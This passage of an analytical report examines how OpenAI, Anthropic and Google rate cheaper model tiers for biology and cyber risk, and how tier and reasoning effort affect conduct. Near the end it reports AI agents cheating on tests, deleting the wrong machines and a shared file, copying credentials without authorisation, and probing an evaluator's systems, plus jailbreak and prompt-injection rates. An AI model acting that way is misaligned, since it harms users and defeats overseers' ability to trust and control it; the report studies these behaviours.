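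The results with hints are more convincing. The smaller model solved the same scenario consistently and was the first model to solve the hardest one, an attack on an online retailer. OpenAI said this was probably because the larger model, gpt-5-thinking, typically worked for a shorter time. The larger model might have caught up if it had been made to keep working, but a tester who ran only that model would have underestimated the family. Neither model was near the High threshold, so the mistake would not have changed a rating.

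Which of two models is stronger can also depend on the token budget. On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Sol solved more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol for the same number of output tokens. But GPT-5.6 Sol could use many more tokens, and its best result was 30.3%, against 22.1% for GPT-6 Sol. A tester with a small token budget would have wrongly picked GPT-6 Sol as the stronger model. These two models belong to different generations, but the same could happen with two tiers of one generation.

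More reasoning sometimes makes performance worse, an effect known as *inverse scaling*. OpenAI saw this on PostTrainBench Lite, which gives an agent five hours and one graphics processor to improve a small language model's score on a benchmark. At higher effort, OpenAI's models sometimes tuned their work too narrowly to the evaluation, which was poor research practice and also lowered their results. Similarly, models in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment spoiled good answers on HealthBench.

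A dip at max effort on one benchmark may still be noise, especially if it comes from only a few runs. It is more likely to be real if it recurs in new runs and on other tests of the same skill, or if the transcripts show a cause, as they do for the over-narrow tuning on PostTrainBench Lite. These checks matter less when every model scores close to 0% or 100%, because the test can't rank them.

Inverse scaling is no reason to think a model is less dangerous, because an attacker can turn the effort down. Testers need to run the model at several effort settings and use the best result, rather than assume that max is the top configuration.

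Special training is a more serious threat to the ordering. Sol should normally beat Luna because it is bigger and the two had broadly similar training. That reasoning no longer holds if a developer gives a small model extra training in one domain, as it might for a security product such as Google's Flash Cyber models. Even ordinary tiers can have unexpected strengths, as Terra's lead over Sol on NanoGPT suggests. A general-purpose flagship's result therefore shouldn't clear a specialist model without a direct comparison in the specialist's domain.

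### How much error the argument can tolerate

The second premise asks for more than the conclusion needs. It doesn't matter if another configuration is slightly better than the top one, provided that both are well below the threshold. Let d be the most by which any other configuration could plausibly beat the one tested. Every configuration is then below the threshold if

c(t) + d < T,

where c(t) is the capability of the tested configuration and T is the threshold, as before.

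For DNA design, Sol's win rate was 13.7%, and the indicative threshold is 90%. GPT-5.5 Pro beat Sol by 2.8 percentage points. Even a configuration that beat Sol by ten times that margin would win only 41.7% of the time, so Sol's result can still clear the other configurations despite this exception.

When the top configuration scores closer to the threshold, its result is weaker evidence that the other configurations fall below it. On ProtocolQA, a test of troubleshooting published laboratory procedures, Sol scored 43.5% against a threshold of 54%. A gain of 10.5 points would be enough to reach the threshold, and on FrontierMath a larger token budget alone added 11.7 points. To use a result this close in a rule-out, a tester would need to measure the other configurations directly.

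VulnLMP doesn't give a score, so nobody can quantify how far Sol was from the Critical threshold. Sol had some of the parts of an exploit, and its successor crossed the threshold within about two months of Sol's public release. A configuration much better than Sol might therefore have crossed it too. Terra and Luna are unlikely to be that much better, given how they compare with Sol and the older models on hacking tests. The gap between tiers can be large in this domain. Among the later GPT-6 models, GPT-6 Sol scored 66.3% on SEC-Bench Pro and GPT-6 Luna scored 34.2%.

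Doubts about the two premises add up. If an evaluator is 95% sure that the top configuration is below the threshold and 90% sure that nothing else in the family is more capable, the chance that at least one premise is false could be as high as 15%. The chance that some configuration is above the threshold is lower if the top configuration is well below it, because another configuration could then be slightly more capable and still be below the threshold.

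OpenAI's Critical rule-out for Terra and Luna holds up fairly well by these standards. It would be stronger if OpenAI had published how many programs it tested and how much compute it used. In general, the argument goes through when:

- the test covers every route to the threshold, with an adequate token budget, parallel attempts and no refusals;
- the proxy tests measure the skill that the threshold is about, and are neither too easy nor too hard to separate the tiers;
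- the comparison uses each tier's best effort setting and a budget large enough for its score to stop rising;
- no tier has had special training in the domain, unless the developer has compared it directly;
- the gap between the top configuration and the threshold is larger than any plausible reversal.

### When the top configuration reaches the threshold

When the top configuration is above the threshold, an evaluator can't infer from that whether the others are above or below it. OpenAI's last two model families of 2026 show both outcomes. In GPT-5.6, Sol reached High in cybersecurity, and so did Terra and Luna. In GPT-6, Astra reached Critical, but Sol and Luna did not.

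OpenAI could not have learned this from Astra's result, so it ran its automated hacking tests on the other two models. In one test, models try to exploit flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, too recently for Astra to have learned about them in training. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, Sol 5.5%, and Luna never. GPT-6 Sol was also about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already found to be below Critical. A cleared model from an earlier family can be a useful comparison when the new flagship is too dangerous for its result to clear the rest of its family.

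The rule-out argument also fails when the result for the top configuration is uncertain. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. This removed the first premise, so Astra's result could no longer be used to clear the lower tiers, even though OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra itself had reached Critical.

If a configuration reaches a threshold, every more capable one does too. When three tiers are reliably ordered in some domain, a developer can therefore rate all of them with two tests by starting with the middle tier at its best settings. If it reaches the threshold, so does the top tier, and only the bottom tier still needs a test. If it falls below the threshold, so does the bottom tier, and only the top tier still needs a test.

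## How developers have rated their cheaper tiers

OpenAI has rated some of its cheaper models on their own test results and others by comparison with a stronger or older model. In several cases it gave a High rating as a precaution, before the evidence was complete.

In January 2025 OpenAI rated o3-mini, a small reasoning model, Medium on a four-level risk scale that it has since dropped. o3-mini was the first OpenAI model to reach Medium for autonomy, so it ranked above the larger o1, released less than two months earlier, in that category. The rating had little practical effect, because OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release models rated Medium.

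High ratings matter more because they trigger extra safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can use a browser and a command line, as High in biology without "definitive evidence" that it met the definition. A month later, OpenAI did the same for gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model of the GPT-5 family. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini apparently got no High rating, since OpenAI later wrote that GPT-5.6 was the first family whose smaller models had received one.

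### GPT-5.5 Instant

That later statement is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI used for everyday chats in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (4 May 2026) rates it High in both biology and cybersecurity, making it the first Instant model with a High rating.

OpenAI based the cybersecurity rating on tests at xhigh effort, although it deployed Instant at low effort. The rating therefore describes what the weights can do rather than what a ChatGPT user could get from them in May. It overstates the risk of the product as sold, but it stays valid longer because a developer can change an effort setting overnight. When OpenAI replaced Instant in August, it gave paying users a slider to set how much effort ChatGPT puts into an answer. If Instant had still been the model behind that slider, a rating based on low effort would have been out of date the same day.

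The tests themselves came from a review of past cyber incidents that caused severe harm. OpenAI concluded that each incident had required three skills, and it used a separate test for each:

- finding advanced exploits, which it tested with capture-the-flag puzzles, where the model breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden string of text;
- automating an attack from start to finish, which it tested on a "cyber range" of simulated networks;
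- working consistently enough to attack many targets or avoid discovery, which it tested with CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications.

OpenAI wrote that a model must excel on all three tests to count as High, and that even this might not be enough. The puzzles have pre-scripted solutions, and the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice an intruder.

Instant scored between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Thinking on the puzzles and on CVE-Bench. On the cyber range it passed 10 of 13 scenarios, against 9 for GPT-5.4 and 12 for GPT-5.5. The lead over GPT-5.4 means little, because a model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would pass 56% of the time, so a one-scenario difference could easily be due to chance.

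OpenAI decided that Instant closely matched GPT-5.4, which it already treated as High, so it gave Instant the same rating. Rating by comparison is quick and keeps similar models at the same level, but any mistake in the older rating carries over to the new one. If GPT-5.4 was rated High only as a precaution, Instant's rating is also only a precaution.

OpenAI had less evidence for the biology rating. Instant beat the average expert on a virology test, but it fell short of the expert baselines on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, the two open-ended tests of laboratory troubleshooting. On a fourth test, of practical laboratory knowledge, it passed only if OpenAI counted refusals as correct. OpenAI treated the launch as High anyway without explaining how it weighed the four results, so the rating looks like another precaution.

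OpenAI did not test Instant for AI self-improvement, the third category it tracks. It reasoned that Instant was below High because the model performed worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several general tests of intelligence.

### Which cheaper tier was first?

Two months later, OpenAI wrote of GPT-5.6 that "smaller and faster members of a model family" had never before received a High rating in any category. Both statements can be true, depending on what counts as a family. OpenAI treated Instant models as a separate line. It gave GPT-5.5 Instant its own system card, compared it mainly with GPT-5.3 Instant (there was no GPT-5.4 Instant), and did not say whether it was smaller than GPT-5.5 Thinking. But Sol, Terra and Luna came out together as a flagship and two cheaper models.

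For rating risk, it makes more sense to count Instant as a cheaper tier. Even at xhigh effort, Instant scored below GPT-5.5 Thinking, so it was not simply the same model with less time to think. If Instant counts, a cheaper tier was first rated High in May 2026. The first family with every tier rated High came in July.

### Biology scores in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

OpenAI uses the same four tests to decide whether to rate each tier High in biology. All four are about laboratory work, because OpenAI suspects that practical skill is one of the main things a novice lacks.

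The virology test has 350 questions from SecureBio, some with images. Each describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. In May, OpenAI compared Instant with that average, but for GPT-5.6 it raised the threshold to 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

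ProtocolQA has 108 questions about errors in published procedures, and its threshold is based on the scores of 19 scientists. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about errors in unpublished procedures. Its threshold is the 80th percentile of only 12 people's scores, which depends on two or three individuals, so a narrow pass or fail is weak evidence. The threshold on the practical-knowledge test is the score that the experts' most common answer to each question would earn.

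The table gives percentages. For GPT-5.6 it shows the best-scoring tier in July.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-5.6, best tier | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.5 (Sol) | 50.6 | 49.1 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 43.5 (Sol) | 44.4 | 34.9 |
| Practical laboratory knowledge | 80 | 84.1 (Terra) | 79.2 | 69.2 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 48.0 (Sol) | 45.3 | 38.6 |

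OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 scored above the thresholds on three of four tests, counting across the whole family. Sol had the top score on two of those three tests and Terra on the other. All three tiers passed the virology test and failed ProtocolQA, but the family-wide count doesn't show how many tests Luna passed on its own.

When OpenAI released updated versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT in August, it reported a separate count for Luna, and each model passed three of the four tests. The updated Luna scored higher than the updated Sol on practical knowledge, with 82.97%, although that score counts refusals as correct and the difference could be due to chance. These tests therefore support rating Luna High about as well as they support rating Sol High.

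The test results aren't conclusive for either model, because OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps a novice, while the tests compare the model with experts. A model that outscores most virologists on written questions might still fail to get a beginner through a difficult procedure. OpenAI's High rating in biology therefore remains a precaution for all three tiers.

SecureBio's tests give some independent support, but only for Sol. SecureBio had OpenAI turn off the biology filters, and also tested a version of Sol without guardrails. According to OpenAI, SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, but had important limits in judgement and communication. Laboratory experts aren't novices, so this finding is only indirectly relevant to the High threshold.

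OpenAI rated both GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High, although each passed only two tests. Sol missed the practical-knowledge threshold by less than one point, a gap that could easily be due to chance on a 60-question test. Luna passed TroubleshootingBench by 2.2 points, which could also easily be due to chance, since the test's standard error is about 4 points.

Refusals may explain part of the drop from three passes to two. The GPT-6 models refuse more biology requests than GPT-5.6 did, and OpenAI's table for them doesn't show a score adjusted for refusals. That adjustment raised Astra's score by almost 27 points on what appears to be the same test. About seven refusals out of 60 would be enough for the adjustment to move Luna from 69.2% to above 80%. Given such results, a High rating is safer.

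### Cybersecurity scores in GPT-5.6

The GPT-5.6 tiers have firmer ratings in cybersecurity, where OpenAI did not describe the High rating as a precaution. All three tiers passed the High threshold on OpenAI's capture-the-flag puzzles, and even Luna scored higher than GPT-5.4.

OpenAI therefore had two reasons to rate Luna High. The model passed an absolute threshold, and it beat an older model rated High. That is better evidence than OpenAI had for rating Instant in May, when it relied on a rough tie with GPT-5.4.

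The comparison may slightly favor Luna, though. OpenAI chose the 63 puzzles because GPT-5.3 Codex, an earlier coding model, rarely solved them even with a lot of compute. That choice lowers GPT-5.3 Codex's score and may also lower the scores of close relatives that share its weaknesses. If GPT-5.4 is such a relative, a fresh set of puzzles might show a smaller gap between it and Luna. On ExploitGym, which OpenAI did not select in this way, Luna scores about the same as GPT-5.4, which is still enough for a High rating if GPT-5.4 deserved one.

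The outside testers, Irregular and AISI, tested only Sol from this model family. Their results are still relevant to Terra because they also tested GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found Terra close to GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. Irregular judged Sol to be on par with GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. On its long attack scenarios, Sol succeeded 28% of the time, about three points more than GPT-5.5. On AISI's expert-level puzzles, Sol scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 85%, with overlapping margins of error. Terra is therefore probably not far behind Sol on this kind of task, and it would have been hard to defend rating Sol High and Terra lower.

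None of the three reached High in AI self-improvement, the category in which Terra beat Sol on NanoGPT. This test measures how much an agent can shorten the training of a small language model on one processor. Terra cut the training time by 14.5%, compared with 72% for the best human solution, so its unexpected lead over Sol did not affect the rating.

METR also tested Sol on software tasks but didn't trust the measurement because Sol cheated unusually often, for example by exploiting bugs in the test environment. METR instead relied on other results and on incident reports from OpenAI to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

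### The August versions of Sol and Luna

On 6 August OpenAI released new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT while keeping the July versions in Codex, its coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. For a time there were two models called GPT-5.6 Sol and two called GPT-5.6 Luna, so a tier's name alone no longer identified which model OpenAI had rated.

OpenAI gave the August versions the same ratings as the July ones. It tested their capabilities at maximum effort to find an upper bound. For cybersecurity, it tested near-final versions instead of the finished models, and said it had added no training aimed at cyber skills between the two. That is a reasonable shortcut, although general training can also make a model better at hacking.

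The updated Luna barely fits its High rating in cybersecurity. It passed the threshold on the puzzles but not on CVE-Bench, while Sol passed both. On the cyber range, Luna completed 8 of 13 scenarios (61.5%), and Sol completed 10 of the 12 for which it had results (83.3%). Luna failed the same four scenarios as GPT-5.4, plus one in which the attacker must download a program and work out how to exploit it.

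Under the standard OpenAI set out in May, a model must excel on all three types of test to be rated High. The updated Luna excelled on only one. OpenAI still rated it High, explaining only that the rating matched that of the earlier GPT-5.6 models.

The rating is defensible. CVE-Bench measures consistency, because it averages the success of single attempts, but an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can try again at little cost with a cheap model like Luna. Luna's result on the cyber range also differs from GPT-5.4's by only one scenario, which could be bad luck. Even so, the August cybersecurity rating looks more like a precaution than the July one.

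The August release showed how OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical in biology. OpenAI had three tests for that threshold and ran only two on the updated Sol. Both results were far too low to meet it, and under what OpenAI called the "currently applicable majority rule", the third test could not have changed the outcome.

OpenAI skipped the test on which the July version had come closest to the threshold. Sol had reached 88% of the threshold for predicting which altered virus shells assemble well, compared with 25% for picking out proteins that bind and 15% for designing DNA. If exceeding the threshold on one test were enough for a Critical rating, OpenAI would have needed to run all three. A majority rule is harder to trigger by accident, but it could miss a model that is dangerously good at one part of biological design and mediocre at the rest.

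OpenAI evidently doesn't require a model to pass a majority of tests to reach its High threshold. It rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna High, though each passed only two of four tests.

### Split ratings in GPT-6

With GPT-6, OpenAI's tiers received different ratings in the same category for the first time that year. Astra was rated Critical in cybersecurity, while Sol and Luna were rated High. The name Sol can mislead, because it was the flagship in GPT-5.6 in July but a cheaper alternative to Astra in GPT-6 in September.

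OpenAI relied on its automated hacking tests to place both cheaper tiers below Critical, and its internal Safety Advisory Group considered the evidence sufficient.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws in JavaScript engines) | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% | 79.1% |
| Sandbox Bench (mostly unknown flaws) | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
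| Exploits for flaws disclosed in June to August 2026 | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% | not reported |

Sandbox Bench is the most persuasive of these for a Critical rating, because most of the flaws it covers were unknown before the test. However, it doesn't distinguish Luna from Sol. SEC-Bench Pro does, but Astra scores only about six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on it. A rater who had seen only those results could easily have put Astra and Sol in the same category.

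There is less evidence for the High rating. OpenAI used puzzles and CVE-Bench to rate the GPT-5.6 tiers, but it reported no results on either for GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna. The High rating for GPT-6 Sol is justified without them, because it performs about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, which already had that rating. The case for Luna is weaker, because it scored about half as much as GPT-6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro and on ExploitGym (11.6% against 22.1%). Luna also scored 43.4% against GPT-6 Sol's 81.7% on ExploitBench, where models turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI warned that the ExploitBench scores might be too high because the models could have seen the flaws in training.

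So Luna's High rating in cybersecurity seems to rest mostly on continuity with GPT-5.6 Luna. If the rating is too high, it will inconvenience some legitimate users, but no dangerous model will have been missed. It would be more serious to rate Luna below Critical if it had reached that level, but there is good direct evidence that it has not.

Separate model updates quickly make such ratings outdated. On 7 October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) announced an update to both models, and on 26 October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra.

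The September gap between the flagship and the cheaper tiers is not a safe guide to later releases such as Terra. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, Terra performed on par with GPT-6 Astra at a tenth of the price per token on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer work such as turning architectural drawings into a 3D model. That result doesn't establish that Terra has Critical hacking ability. But anyone who rated Terra below Critical because of its size or price would have to explain why it was so close to the flagship in professional work and far behind in hacking. Only hacking tests could show whether it is far behind.

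By 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covered new versions of both Astra and Sol, so a rating of GPT-6 Sol can't be used for GPT-6.2 Sol. The card has separate groups of tests for High and Critical in biology, but in cybersecurity only Critical has its own group, which makes sense after a year in which even Luna was rated High. It also covers the internal deployment of both models, whereas the September card described special internal controls for Astra and models based on it.

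### OpenAI's ratings side by side

The table shows OpenAI's ratings from May to September 2026. "Compared" means that OpenAI relied on a different model's results for that part of the rating.

| Tier | Date | Biology | Cybersecurity | Tested or compared | Effort reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | May | High | High | Tested for High; cyber rating set by comparison with GPT-5.4 | xhigh in cyber tests, low in use |
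| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | High | High | Tested for High and Critical | Range of settings |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July | High | High | Tested for High; compared with Sol for Critical | Range of settings |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July | High | High | Tested for High; compared with Sol for Critical | Range of settings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, updated | August | High | High | Tested for High and, in biology, Critical; compared with July version for Critical in cyber | Maximum |
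| GPT-5.6 Luna, updated | August | High | High | Tested for High; compared with other GPT-5.6 models for Critical | Maximum |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Below Critical | Critical | Tested for Critical | Long runs with up to 64 subagents |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | High | High | Tested in biology for High and Critical, and in cyber for Critical | Maximum on ExploitBench |
| GPT-6 Luna | September | High | High | Tested in biology for High and in cyber for Critical; compared with GPT-5.6 Sol for Critical in biology | Maximum on ExploitBench |

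OpenAI tested every cheaper tier in some way, but it relied on comparisons with other models much more readily to rule out Critical than to assign High. This is mostly sound, because a stronger model's result can show that a weaker model falls below a threshold, but not that it reaches one. To rate Instant and Luna High, OpenAI instead compared them with GPT-5.4, a model of roughly similar strength.

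OpenAI's reporting of effort improved over these months. For Instant, it gave results at a setting that users could not select. For GPT-5.6, it published curves showing how a tier's score changes with effort. It then gave each tier one rating per category, nine in all, and applied each rating at every effort setting, even though a model at low effort may fall well short of the threshold. A single rating is simpler to enforce, and OpenAI doesn't have to repeat the assessment every time it changes the default setting.

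### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic gave tiers of one generation different ratings more than a year before GPT-6. When it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it placed Opus under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards aimed mainly at chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and left Sonnet at Level 2. Opus had not clearly reached the Level 3 threshold, but Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had. It could still rule this out for Sonnet.

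Anthropic moved its middle tier, Sonnet, from Level 2 to Level 3 in four months. It released Claude Sonnet 4.5 under Level 3 in September 2025, and two weeks later it released the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 under Level 2.

Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4 score almost the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Anthropic placed Opus 4 at Level 3 and Haiku 4.5 at Level 2. One explanation is that Haiku had weaker weapons knowledge than its general ability would suggest, as we would expect from the evidence on small models and obscure facts. Another is that Anthropic had become more confident in its tests and could rule out risks in October that it couldn't in May. In either case, a general index would have been a poor substitute for testing Haiku directly.

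Among Anthropic's newer releases, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so a rating of the underlying capability has to apply to both, even if the risk of using them differs. Claude Sonnet 5 is a separate tier, and Anthropic's comparison of it with the stronger Opus and Mythos classes can only help rule out a level of risk.

In August 2025, Google published a separate model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a mode that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. Google found that Deep Think had reached its early-warning threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which sits below the Critical Capability Level and prompts closer study. The ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off an early warning in cybersecurity, but Google had not reported one for these risks. Google would have missed the new warning if it had relied on Pro's card,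 as OpenAI relied on o3's when it released o3-pro.

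## How behaviour and refusals vary with tier and effort

Testing a family's top configuration can rule out a dangerous capability in the weaker tiers, but not a harmful propensity. If the flagship can't write a browser exploit, a weaker tier almost certainly can't either, but it may often delete the wrong files even if the flagship rarely does. Careless mistakes like this require no skill, and the developer may have trained good conduct into one tier more thoroughly than into another.

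### Conduct of the GPT-5.6 tiers

OpenAI ran many of the same behavioural tests on Sol, Terra and Luna. The table shows how often each model did the right thing. The refusal scores are for the models without the external filters that protect the public service.

| Test | Sol (%) | Terra (%) | Luna (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user's work intact | 83 | 81 | 73 |
| Leaves it intact and completes the task correctly | 44 | 37 | 32 |
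| Answers severe biology requests safely | 94.3 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
| Answers dual-use biology requests safely | 91.1 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| Helps with harmless biology requests | 98.9 | 97.8 | 98.9 |
| Handles real users' cybersecurity requests safely | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Ignores malicious instructions hidden in search and tool results | 91.0 | 94.6 | 89.7 |
| Stays within policy in long conversations about self-harm | 85.6 | 94.7 | 90.5 |
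| Avoids prohibited gore | 70.8 | 60.0 | 58.5 |

In the first test, the model has to finish a task without overwriting changes that the testers planted in its workspace to look like a user's. Luna overwrote them in 27% of runs, about 1.6 times as often as Sol, which did so in 17%. A model could get a perfect score by doing nothing, so the second row counts only runs in which it also completed the task. Among the runs that left the user's work intact, Sol got the task right 53% of the time and Luna 44%.

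Part of this gap probably reflects skill, because working around someone else's edits is hard. But skill doesn't explain why GPT-5.5, an older and generally weaker model than Sol, left the user's work intact 88% of the time. One possible reason is that OpenAI used to add cautious instructions to the prompt in this test and stopped with GPT-5.6, relying on training instead.

On severe biology requests, the best and worst tiers differ by only 0.7 points. All three scored slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%, and this drop between generations was larger than any difference between tiers. OpenAI trained the whole family to refuse such requests, and a model may not need to be large to recognise a plainly dangerous question.

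The order changes on other tests. Terra was the best of the three at ignoring the hidden instructions used in *prompt injection* attacks. In the self-harm conversations, where a simulated user tries to draw out bad answers, Sol broke policy in 14.4% of its messages and Terra in 5.3%. Sol did best on gore. OpenAI published no margins of error with these scores, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the larger gaps don't all favour the same model.

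OpenAI ran some of its most realistic tests only on Sol. To forecast how Sol would behave in public use, OpenAI had it write new replies to past ChatGPT conversations. It ran a similar test using its own staff's coding tasks. Given Luna's scores on the overwriting test, running the coding test on Luna seems at least as important as running it on Sol.

Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models show a similar mixture. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 82.6% of malicious requests when operating a computer, more than either larger model, Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, refused 58.9%. But Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Sonnet and Opus on one prompt-injection benchmark, mainly when it operated a computer through the screen. For an agent that reads strangers' emails, resistance to prompt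 injection matters more than refusals, because an attack would come from the emails rather than from the user.

Behaviour also depends on the set-up around the model. With a near-final version of the instructions that Anthropic uses in its own app, Haiku 5.5 gave harmless responses to 99.71% of harmful requests. When developers accessed it without such instructions, it did worse than Haiku 4.5 in longer conversations about weapons. Developers often use cheap tiers this way, so test results from the company's own app may not apply to their products.

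### Cheating in the Gray Swan tracker

Outside testers have begun to compare how often models cheat. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a test of *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

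The table also gives the tracker's figures for how often a single attempt with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) gets help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Cheating (%) | Chemical jailbreaks (%) | Biological jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 | – | – |
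| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 | – | – |

Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more than Gemini 4 Neon, but this is weak evidence that Google's cheaper tiers cheat more. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Neon as a lower-cost model too, and the two models belong to different generations, so Google may have improved its training between them. Cheating by Anthropic's flagships fell sharply in a single update, from 14.1% of runs with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, according to Faisal.

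Comparisons within a generation are fairer. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are effectively tied on cheating, because their rates differ by only 0.3 points, less than one run in 125, the smallest number of runs that the design allows. Cheating rates for Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and the lowest was for Neon, which Google promotes for its low price. The gap of 10.6 points between Neon and Hydrogen is probably real, since it is about two and a half standard errors if each model made 125 independent runs. In *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), Google describes the model of that name as its strongest.

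Jailbreaks succeed less often against Astra than against Sol, by about a percentage point or less, but the gap can widen when attackers try repeatedly. If fifty attempts were independent, at least one chemical jailbreak would succeed 51% of the time against Astra and 69% of the time against Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer may ban the account first, but a test that stops after one attempt still makes tiers look more alike than they are to a persistent attacker. A cheaper tier can also be harder to jailbreak. In Gray Swan's public jailbreaking contest in November, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding.

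AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* looks for the same behaviour in hacking tests. AISI used a second model to read each run's records and flag any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, and AISI saw no clear trend with capability. It concluded that a developer's training methods substantially shape cheating. If so, whether a cheap tier cheats like the flagship should depend substantially on whether the two had the same training.

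Two models from the same developer can rank differently on different tests. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both could attack decoy systems, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra drew about half as many flags for severe misbehaviour. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports the reverse for an evaluation in which models played the part of a hacker. Astra attacked software suppliers outside the agreed targets more often than Sol or GPT-5.5 did. A model's good conduct on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on another.

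### Why longer reasoning can help or hurt

More reasoning gives a model time to recall its rules, notice that an innocent-looking question is part of a dangerous project, or check who owns a file before deleting it. OpenAI trains its models to reason this way and says this helps them resist attempts to get around safety rules.

A model that thinks for longer also tends to keep working for longer, and every extra step is another chance to do something wrong. Suppose each step of a task carries a 0.1% chance of an unauthorised action, independently of the others. A run of n steps then includes at least one with probability

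1 − 0.999^n.

As an invented example, if a model has a 0.1% chance of causing trouble at each step, independent of the other steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 4.9% over 50 steps and 39% over 500. If higher effort halved the chance at each step, the 500-step figure would fall to 22%, still more than four times the 50-step figure. A model can therefore become more careful at each step and still cause more trouble per task, because it takes more steps.

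Persistence becomes more dangerous when a model meets an obstacle. When a user told Sol to delete three virtual machines and it couldn't find them, it chose three others, stopped the programs running on them and removed working files. In another case, a user asked Sol to keep a job running. When Sol couldn't read some cloud files, it searched for saved login credentials and copied them to another machine without the user's authorisation. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a set-up error, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

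Longer reasoning can also give a model more opportunity to rationalise cheating. AISI saw cases in which a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

### Experiments on reasoning length

In January 2025, OpenAI researchers published *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, which tested o1-preview and o1-mini against several kinds of attack. Attacks generally succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, even though the researchers had not trained the models against them. Exceptions included requests where the safety policy itself was ambiguous. The models mostly answered single prompts, so the results are limited evidence about agents that act for hours.

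Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, controlled the length of reasoning more directly. They took two small models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, that could already reason for a requested number of tokens. They trained both models further on safety examples, rewarding safe answers and reasoning of the requested length, then tested them on 60 jailbreak prompts with 512, 1,024, 2,048 or 3,600 tokens of reasoning. Safety improved as reasoning grew longer.

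Balaji and colleagues also tested quantized versions of the models, which originally had 16-bit weights. With 8-bit weights, safety scores fell by only 3% to 7%. With 4-bit weights and 512 tokens of reasoning, the share of safe answers fell from 40% to 10%, or from 24 prompts to six. A developer who heavily quantizes a model to make a cheap tier and runs it at low effort could therefore lose safety from both.

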